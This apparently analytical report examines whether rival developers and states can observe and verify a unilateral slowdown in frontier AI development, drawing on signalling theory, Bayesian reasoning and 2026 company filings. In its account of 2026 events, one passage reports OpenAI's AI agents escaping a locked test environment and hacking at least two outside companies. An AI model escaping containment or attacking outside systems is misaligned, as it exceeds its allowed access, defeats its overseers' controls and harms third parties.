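# Whether rivals can observe and verify a unilateral slowdown in frontier AI development

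## What counts as a slowdown, and who is watching

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. A developer slows down when it deliberately reduces the rate at which it makes its models more capable, and the slowdown is unilateral if no agreement obliges anyone else to do the same. Many people in the industry want development to slow down because they fear that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. The usual objection is that a developer that slows down alone lets a competitor take the lead.

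The strength of the objection depends partly on what competitors can find out. If they can tell that a developer has slowed and that it chose to, they at least have the option of slowing in return. But from outside, restraint (slowing by choice when the developer could have gone faster) looks much like a shortage of chips or a failed project. It can also look like concealment, where a developer only appears to slow while continuing at full pace. What the developer has slowed determines which of these explanations a rival can rule out.

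### How a frontier model is made

AI development starts with chips and electricity, which supply the computing power, or "compute", that a developer divides between research, training and serving its customers. Some developers mainly rent compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates how much compute each large developer uses, separately from how much it owns.

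Researchers use part of the compute for experiments to find better training methods. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so they can partly substitute for chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 such improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed for development doubled every year.

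Training itself then begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains during 2025 came increasingly from work after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before answering, whereas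 earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more data.

Developers usually use a finished model internally before they release it, and they may never release it. Internal deployment affects the pace of development because the developer can use the new model to help build the next one. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Release, to paying customers or to everyone, is the last stage and the only one designed for outsiders to see.

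In practice, developers run several models through these stages at once and go back to improve old ones, so a delay at one stage does not necessarily delay development overall.

### Five ways to slow

A developer that wants to slow down has at least five options, and they act on different stages.

| Way to slow | What changes | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or rent less compute | The supply of chips and power, and in time the size of experiments and training runs | Work on the chips already in place; the search for better methods |
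| Move compute away from capability research | Experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning all get less | The number of chips, their power use, service to customers |
| Delay a training run | Pretraining of the next model | Experiments, reinforcement learning on existing models, internal deployment, releases |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Internal deployment | Experiments and training, with older models helping; release |
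| Withhold a release | Release | Potentially everything inside the company |

Buying less compute is the bluntest of these and probably the slowest to take effect. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the chips they have, so capability still rises, though by less than it would have. A company can also offset buying fewer chips by renting more.

A more direct way to slow down is to move compute away from making models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) sketches a split that a government might require, with perhaps 70% of a company's compute going to outside customers, 25% to safety research that the company must publish, and 5% to making models more capable. A company could also adopt such a split on its own. Its data centers would draw the same power as before and it could earn more from customers, so the change would be nearly invisible from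 outside.

The difficulty with this option is defining what counts as capability research. A company could have an outside customer generate training data on its models and then buy the data back, or it could train on the logs of ordinary customer use. It could also label capability research as safety research, and much real work is both. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that a company could not evade by renaming its projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The simplest rule they considered treats everything an AI company does as capability work. That rule is hard to evade, but it gives the company no credit for shifting compute to safety. Any claim about "capabilities compute", the computing power a developer spends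 on making models more capable, therefore needs a definition before anyone can test it.

Anthropic chose the third option in November 2026, when it moved the pretraining of its next Claude model to January. How much such a delay slows a developer depends on what it does in the meantime. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a developer can make large gains without improving its pretraining. Lorica also reports Anthropic's own warning that companies under a pretraining limit could use the time to find better training methods. A run that starts six weeks late with better methods may set its developer back by much less than six weeks.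 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, named advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's weaknesses.

The fourth option targets the loop in which each model helps to build its successor. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait, with only models trained at least nine months earlier allowed to assist AI research. In its modelling, such a rule slows progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones. The public could also get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. To enforce the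 rule, auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it amounted to AI research, which a competitor cannot do from news reports.

Withholding a release is easy to notice, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown. The company can keep using the model internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as an area where outsiders know especially little. A model may also be unavailable because of government action rather than the company's own restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

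### Observation, verification and two kinds of rival

Observation means learning about a developer from evidence that the developer did not arrange for the observer, such as a building permit or a missed product launch. Verification is much more demanding, because it means checking a specific claim with evidence good enough to expose a false one. Suppose a company announces that it has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. If a rival then sees no new model in the spring, that is consistent with the announcement, but also with a failed run or a finished model that the company is keeping private. To verify the claim, the rival would need something like records of the work done on all the company's chips, including rented ones, complete enough to reveal a hidden run in any data center.

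It also matters whether the rival is a company or a state. A competing company buys from the same suppliers, recruits from the same pool of researchers and can pay for access to released models. It has no satellites, and competition law may restrict what it can agree with the developer it is watching. A rival state has its own tools for watching other states, such as satellites and signals interception, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. It can also order its own developers to slow down. But a state has more to lose if it is deceived, because its security is at stake as well as its commercial interests.

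Both have to judge quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year and may be only six months. With gaps this small, a rival that waits six months for clear evidence may find that the order of the leading companies has changed.

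A slowdown can affect even a rival that does not believe in it. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on their models' outputs and stealing their methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. That would reduce the disadvantage of slowing first, but the Chinese side could not tell from this alone why there was less to copy.

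Without an agreement, neither kind of rival has a right to inspect anything. OpenAI cannot demand Anthropic's training records, and Chinese officials cannot inspect a data center in Texas. The nearest thing to a common set of rules among American developers is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves", which falls far short of giving competitors access. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because developers have trade secrets to protect. Still, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside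 frontier labs* (2026) concedes that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies.

### How the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI development go back at least to 2023, but no leading developer proposed to act on them until the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, but outsiders had only his statement to rely on.

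A week later, on 28 July according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories later numbered 1,386 and included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. The statement said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", that the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not exist, and that the US government should support an international effort to build them. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Meanwhile, Altman, whose researchers had helped shape the text, was talking to the White House about tools that would keep open the option of slowing down.

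Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory puzzle in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the game is played only once, seeing the other side's move changes nothing, because racing is the better choice either way. When the game repeats, each side can base its next move on the other's last one, and continued cooperation can become worthwhile, but only if each side can tell what the other did.

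On 12 September Amodei published an essay that went further than the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing: AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, he wrote. It meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

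1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

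Only the first step was unilateral, and it was a commitment to let people look, not to slow down. Amodei also limited any slowdown to the size of democracies' lead over China, arguing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that.

The heads of competing companies agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", Altman then agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman added that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

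These endorsements were easy to make, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, said as much that night. He argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. The challenge works only if outsiders can tell whether the companies have complied. Berkowitz was not sure the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

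## How a rival reasons from what it sees to what it believes

If a company accepted Sacks's dare and slowed down alone, its competitors would probably first notice something missing, such as an expected model release. At least four explanations would fit: restraint, concealment, failure and shortage.

A failure may be a training run that went wrong or a finished model too disappointing to sell, and a shortage may be of chips, electricity or money. The rival's best response depends on which of the four explanations is true. A rival that wants everyone to slow down can follow a developer that is showing restraint, but if it slows down to match one that is hiding its progress, it falls behind without knowing it. Failures and shortages slow a developer only until it finds the fault or the chips arrive, so a rival may treat them as a chance to take the lead.

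A rival cannot use a company's announcement to distinguish between these explanations for a delay, because a developer whose training run has failed has an obvious reason to describe the delay as caution. The delay still counts as a failure, since the developer would have gone faster if it could.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its odds form compares two explanations at a time:

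posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability the rival gives one explanation divided by the probability it gives the other, before it sees the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the evidence barely helps the rival choose between the two explanations, however striking it looks.

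Suppose a sceptical rival starts by giving restraint a 10% chance and failure, a chip shortage and concealment 30% each. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) It then sees nine months pass without a release. The probability of this is 0.8 under either restraint or failure. It is 0.7 under a shortage, because a company with too few chips can still release small models, and 0.5 under concealment, because a company working at full pace usually wants to sell the results.

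Next, an auditor reports that the company has cut its capabilities compute. The auditor would probably report this if the company were restrained (0.7). A pretender would have to fool the auditor (0.1), and a company whose training run had failed would normally put more compute into trying again (0.05). A company short of chips might well make the cut (0.3), because it needs its chips for paying customers.

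| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of nine months without a release | Belief after that | Likelihood of the audited cut | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10% | 0.8 | 12% | 0.7 | 38% |
| Concealment | 30% | 0.5 | 22% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Failure | 30% | 0.8 | 35% | 0.05 | 8% |
| Shortage | 30% | 0.7 | 31% | 0.3 | 43% |

Nine months of silence moves the rival's belief in restraint by only two percentage points. The audit moves it much further, mostly by making concealment and failure less likely. The odds of restraint against concealment began at 1 to 3. The silence multiplies them by 1.6 and the audit by 7, which brings them to almost 4 to 1. The same two findings multiply the odds of restraint against shortage by only 1.14 and 2.33, which brings them to 8 to 9, and shortage is still the leading explanation.

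The rival lacks evidence that the company could have gone faster. Suppose it now learns that the company received every chip it ordered, and suppose the probability of this is 0.2 under a shortage and 0.8 under each of the other explanations. The probability of restraint then rises to about 57%, and the probability of a shortage falls to 16%. Learning about the chip deliveries would change the rival's estimates more than another nine months of silence, even though the deliveries reveal nothing about anyone's intentions.

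The result is sensitive to the rival's guesses. If the rival thought a pretender had an even chance of fooling the auditor, the audit would leave restraint at 27% and concealment as the most likely explanation at 36%. The arithmetic also assumes that, under each explanation, the silence and the audit result are independent. That is doubtful for a shortage, because a company too short of chips to finish a model is especially likely to be moving chips to customers. Allowing for this would raise the probability of a shortage further.

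### Signals, indices and who pays

How likely a rival is to see a piece of evidence if the developer is hiding continued work depends on how hard that evidence is to fake. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states read one another, built a theory around this idea in 1970. According to Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, he distinguished signals, which are easy to send, from indices, which are too difficult to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. A blog post announcing a slowdown is a signal, since a developer that is only pretending to slow down can publish the same post. A data center's electricity use is closer to an index, because nobody can train a large model without power, but serving customers takes power too. Much of the evidence that is hard to fake concerns what a developer is able to do, while the rival also wants to know what it has chosen to do.

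A costly signal can be informative, but only if it costs more for those who would send it falsely. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but an amount y costs the first group y and the second only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets that education ends up with 2 − y\*, which is worse than the wage of 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

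For a slowdown, the equivalent condition is that a pretender must lose more from the act than a restrained developer does. Withholding a release doesn't meet this condition, because both lose the same sales, and the pretender may even lose less overall since it still has a better model to use in its own research. A real cut in capabilities compute does meet it, because the pretender would have to give up progress it was secretly counting on, while the restrained developer had already decided to forgo that progress and only has to pay for the audit.

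The condition must also hold separately for each explanation the developer wants to rule out. Spence notes that education can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because it may be easier for people with one ability but not for people with another. Similarly, a cut in capabilities compute is a large sacrifice for a company that is only pretending to slow down, but a small one for a company that has too few chips to do much research anyway. This is why the audit in the worked example ruled out concealment but not a chip shortage.

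AI differs from Spence's job market in two ways. An employer eventually learns how good each worker is and corrects its beliefs, but a rival may never learn whether a past slowdown was sincere, and there have been few slowdowns to learn from. Job applicants also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas frontier developers are few and interact constantly. Rivals would be less likely to believe a company after catching it pretending once, so even its statements that are easy to make carry some weight.

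In Spence's model, any education threshold between 1 and 2 works, though a higher one costs the good workers more. The theory also doesn't determine how long a delay must be to count, so if rivals came to expect six months, a sincere company that offered six weeks would look insincere. What rivals infer from a delay can also change. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists both how easily a signal can be faked and how its meaning changes over time in response to perverse incentives. If regulators or the press began to praise companies for delays, companies would have a reason to announce delays that would have happened anyway.

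### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can attach a cost to a promise. The leader can tie hands by making the commitment in public, so that voters will punish a failure to carry it out, or sink costs by incurring them in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds installment costs, which fall due later whatever the sender of the signal does, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but can partly recover.

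CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023. The report focused mainly on how governments could reveal and assess intentions, but one of its three case studies covered companies that release large language models. Dewey Murdick, who headed the center, told Axios (2023) that a company's "trust me" is a problem when it carries no cost. The report was about responsible development in general, but its mechanisms also apply to a slowdown. The table's middle column gives CSET's examples, and the last column gives possible counterparts for a slowdown.

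| Mechanism | CSET's example for AI | A version for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Naming a date before which no large training run will start |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities | Cancelling a chip order and paying the penalty |
| Installment costs | Continued verification; accounting for the use of chips in data centers | Paying for resident auditors for several years |
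| Reducible costs | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret | A deposit that the company gets back if it keeps to its limits |

Tying hands works less well for promises of cooperation than for threats, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, even though it looks like the best option because a sincere company never incurs the penalty for breaking its word. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but many of them are hawkish and will forgive one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Experiments have found that the public punishes broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. An AI company's investors might be just as forgiving if it resumed training early. Its employees might not be, given how many people at frontier companies signed the July statement on pacing. The strength of a public promise to slow would then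 depend on whether its employees were prepared to resign or speak out, which a rival can only guess.

Sunk costs have a different weakness, because a deceptive actor may be just as willing to bear them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is harder to prove than a slowdown. It argues that an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a peaceful one, because it gets the chance to dominate later, so it will match any sacrifice the peaceful state makes in advance. The same reasoning applies to a company that hopes to win a decisive lead while others hold back. It would willingly pay a large penalty on a chip order to persuade its rivals to slow down. To be convincing, a sacrifice must therefore slow a deceptive company's AI progress, not just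 cost it money.

Patell and Guest regard reducible costs as one of the more promising options. A state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, so its incentive to keep the promise would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish it. But breaking the promise may be worth more than any deposit that a state, let alone a company, could put up.

They also describe a "type shift" problem. Most signalling models assume that the sender's character is fixed, but leaders and their aims change, particularly when great power comes within reach. A board can replace a cautious chief executive, and a company that sincerely slowed down when it was level with its competitors might change its mind after a breakthrough. Evidence of restraint therefore goes out of date, and a rival would want it renewed.

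A further obstacle, according to Yoder, is that an observer often cannot tell which of the sender's interests motivated a cooperative act. A company that moves compute from research to serving customers slows its research but also increases its revenue, so a rival may reasonably suspect that the company acted for the revenue. If so, the company will move the compute back when research becomes more profitable.

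### Kydd's account of reassurance

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that two parties who distrust each other can still begin to cooperate, provided that trustworthy actors will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each is either benign or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. Players of both types get 0 if both defect, and −1 if they cooperate while the other defects. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. In AI, cooperating means slowing down, so a benign developer would most like everyone to slow down, and a hostile one would most like to keep racing while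 others slow down.

Let t be the probability each developer assigns to the other being benign. If they play once, a benign developer has an expected payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it does at least as well by cooperating only if t is at least one half. Below that, two benign developers will race even though neither wants to.

Kydd's solution is to play the game twice, with smaller stakes in the first round. He multiplies the first-round payoffs by a factor α, chosen so that benign players cooperate in that round and hostile ones defect, which reveals each player's type to the other. A hostile player who defects at once can expect 2αt. One who pretends to be benign can expect α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, when the deceived partner cooperates. Pretending is therefore no better than defecting at once if α is at least 2t. A similar comparison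 shows that, when t is below one half, a benign player will risk cooperating in the first round as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

Those two limits leave a gap whenever t is above zero, so in theory no amount of distrust rules out reassurance. But the gap shrinks as trust falls. If t is 30%, any first-round stakes between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second round will work. If t is 10%, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25. A developer would have to choose a delay long enough that a pretender would not accept it for the sake of a bigger advantage later, but short enough that a sincere company could risk it with competitors only a few months behind. Nobody knows how to measure α for a six-week delay, and when trust is low, a developer is unlikely to hit the range by luck.

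Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Benign players recognized one another best at intermediate stakes, as he predicted, but the effect was much weaker than he predicted. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often competed anyway. Low initial trust also did substantial damage, whereas in the theory it only calls for smaller first steps. Chief executives and intelligence officers may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but there is no obvious reason to expect people with far more at stake to be more trusting.

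The rival's own policy affects how much it can learn. If a company promises to slow whenever another developer slows, it gives others a reason to do so. But *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a later modelling paper, shows that the more reliably one side reciprocates, the more a hostile counterpart gains by behaving well temporarily, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. For AI this may be an acceptable trade, because a hostile developer that really cuts its capabilities compute to get others to do the same slows its own research for as long as the cut lasts, whatever it plans to do afterwards.

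### Rivals that will not update

The most direct objection is that the rivals who matter will not change their minds. Some are so sure the other side is acting in bad faith that no evidence could persuade them, and others want to race and will believe whatever justifies racing.

The objector is partly right on the first point. If the rival's prior probability of restraint is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. But evidence can raise a very low prior. Suppose the rival in the worked example had started with 1% for restraint and 33% for each alternative. The silence, the audit and the chip deliveries together would bring restraint to about 11%, which is not enough to act on. One more independent finding, ten times as likely under restraint as under any of the alternatives, would raise it above 50%. So a hostile rival needs more and better evidence, but not an infinite amount.

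Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, hold that states have to assume the worst about one another. Yoder and Haynes reply that this is incoherent as an account of rational behaviour, because a rational state cannot ignore informative evidence. They allow that it may still describe how real people behave, and there is a good deal of evidence that it does. Jervis concluded that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) challenged the usual assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is obvious. In its survey experiments about the Iran nuclear deal, the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to be reassured. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Kertzer and three co-authors, 2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them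 less when new information arrived. The same may be true of boards and security councils, which are also groups.

Yarhi-Milo adds that people's biases and their organizations' interests influence which evidence they find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country may rely on different indicators. A developer is therefore more likely to be believed if it offers several kinds of evidence than if it perfects one. A rival's chief executive might be persuaded by a conversation with someone they know, while its engineers might be persuaded by records of what the chips were doing.

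A preference for racing is harder to overcome than a mistaken belief. A rival that would rather lead alone has no reason to slow down even if it is certain that the other side has, and the proof may encourage it to try to overtake. Evidence of restraint can persuade only those rivals that would slow down if they thought others were doing so too. It could still affect how recklessly the rest behave, since, as Patell and Guest note, fear of American AI may lead foreign governments to take greater risks to keep up. It would also make it harder for a rival to claim that it must race because everyone else is racing, since its own employees and government could check the evidence. Some of them may want to slow down even if its management does not.

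## Capital spending, earnings guidance and purchase commitments

Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, so their spending is usually the easiest thing for a rival to learn about them. Spending is also evidence about whether a developer that slowed down could have gone faster, a question the audit in the worked example left open. But accounts are meant to help investors judge whether a company is likely to make money, and they track the pace of AI development only loosely.

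### From a decision to a published number

A developer that needs more compute for a model it plans to train next year has to commit to it early. Anthropic commits to compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Developers can buy their own chips, but most rent much of their compute from cloud companies. The cloud company records the capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The developer records a running cost once the service begins. That is why Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, although by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

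The first public sign of a developer's plans is often in a supplier's accounts. In September 2025 Oracle, which rents out data centers, announced that its backlog of signed contracts had more than quadrupled in a year to $455 billion. Reporters soon traced most of the latest increase to OpenAI, a private company that published no accounts. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed a contract with Anthropic when it filed to sell shares. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage showing that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) appeared the same day.

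Investors and lenders can also make information about an AI developer's finances public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in Amazon's quarterly report an $8.0 billion investment in Anthropic and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The arrangers reportedly intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, but they had to explain the deal to prospective lenders, and the details reached the press.

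Large US-listed companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file accounts showing what they actually spent. They usually give guidance, a forecast of spending or revenue, at the same time. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported on 28 October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*), so chips that came into use on 1 July first showed up in published results almost four months later.

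Companies going public can report even later. When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, its latest full accounts ran only to June, and some observers accused it of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days after the quarter's end was too soon to have prepared figures to the required standard. Anthropic published the figures a week later. They showed slower growth and an operating loss, but the company probably had not been concealing them.

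A rival that is also a supplier can learn of a slowdown sooner than other rivals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with compute and also compete with it, might learn about its compute needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies. SpaceX is also both a supplier and a competitor. If Anthropic gave notice on its SpaceX contract, SpaceX would know that day, whereas Meta might not find out for months.

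### What companies reported in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Full-year guidance changed as follows.

| Date of guidance | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $175–185 billion | $200 billion | $115–135 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) |
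| July 2026 | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion |
| October 2026 | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion |

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures do not line up with these.

None of these figures is specific to a single AI project. Alphabet's capital spending pays for chips used by Google DeepMind, but also by search, by Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and by other cloud customers. If Alphabet's spending rises, OpenAI can't tell from the total whether the next large model on those chips will be Google's or Anthropic's. Chipmakers' accounts are even less specific. Nvidia's revenue shows how fast the whole industry is buying chips, but it would barely change if one developer stopped buying, because another customer would take the chips.

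Capex also omits what companies have promised to spend later. *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), a review of the summer earnings season by the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took on nearly $900 billion of new AI-related commitments in the second quarter. Alphabet accounted for about $500 billion of that, mostly long-term agreements for infrastructure and electricity. Equipment orders will become capex when the equipment arrives, but rent and power will appear as operating costs. A company could therefore lower its capex while its total obligations grew.

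Higher component prices can also raise capital spending without adding computing power. In April, Microsoft expected $190 billion of capex and finance leases. 李 (2026), in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*, attributes $25 billion of that, or 13%, to more expensive components, because demand for AI chips had tightened the supply of memory.

Chinese figures are smaller and harder to compare. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, roughly a quarter of what Alphabet expects to spend in 2026 alone. In November 2025 Tencent told investors its capital spending for the year would fall short of its guidance because it could not get enough AI chips. An American company that saw only the lower number might have mistaken it for caution. Zhipu and MiniMax, two model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January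 2026, need to publish accounts only twice a year, so a change in their spending could go unreported for eight months.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filings are unusually informative because its whole business is developing and selling frontier models. Its amended prospectus of 2 November listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

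Inferring a trend from these totals requires care. Forlini's figure from the October version of the same prospectus was $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave a figure of as much as $750 billion. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing contained several overlapping measures and at first left the overall total blank, so journalists added up different things. Anthropic did not add hundreds of billions of dollars of compute in a week. Its commitments did grow over a longer period, however. Between the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026, fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

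A rival that used commitments to measure pace would have concluded that Anthropic was speeding up. But the same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and hurt revenue. The October version already disclosed the delay, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) noted five weeks before Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. It is not clear whether these were the same delay. The commitments kept growing, and EconoTimes put them at $900.9 billion by the listing on 19 November.

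Other parts of the filing pointed to acceleration rather than restraint, so a reader could find support for either in it. Mowshowitz read it as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would pace development only if the rest of the industry did. The November amendment added that AI might soon be speeding up progress enough to meet the definition of dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy.

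The accounts help more in judging whether a shortage explains the delay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the Associated Press reports that its share sale then raised $81 billion. A lack of money is therefore very unlikely to be why it was delaying a training run. A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under expensive short-term contracts. A sceptic could argue that it postponed pretraining because the chips were worth more serving customers.

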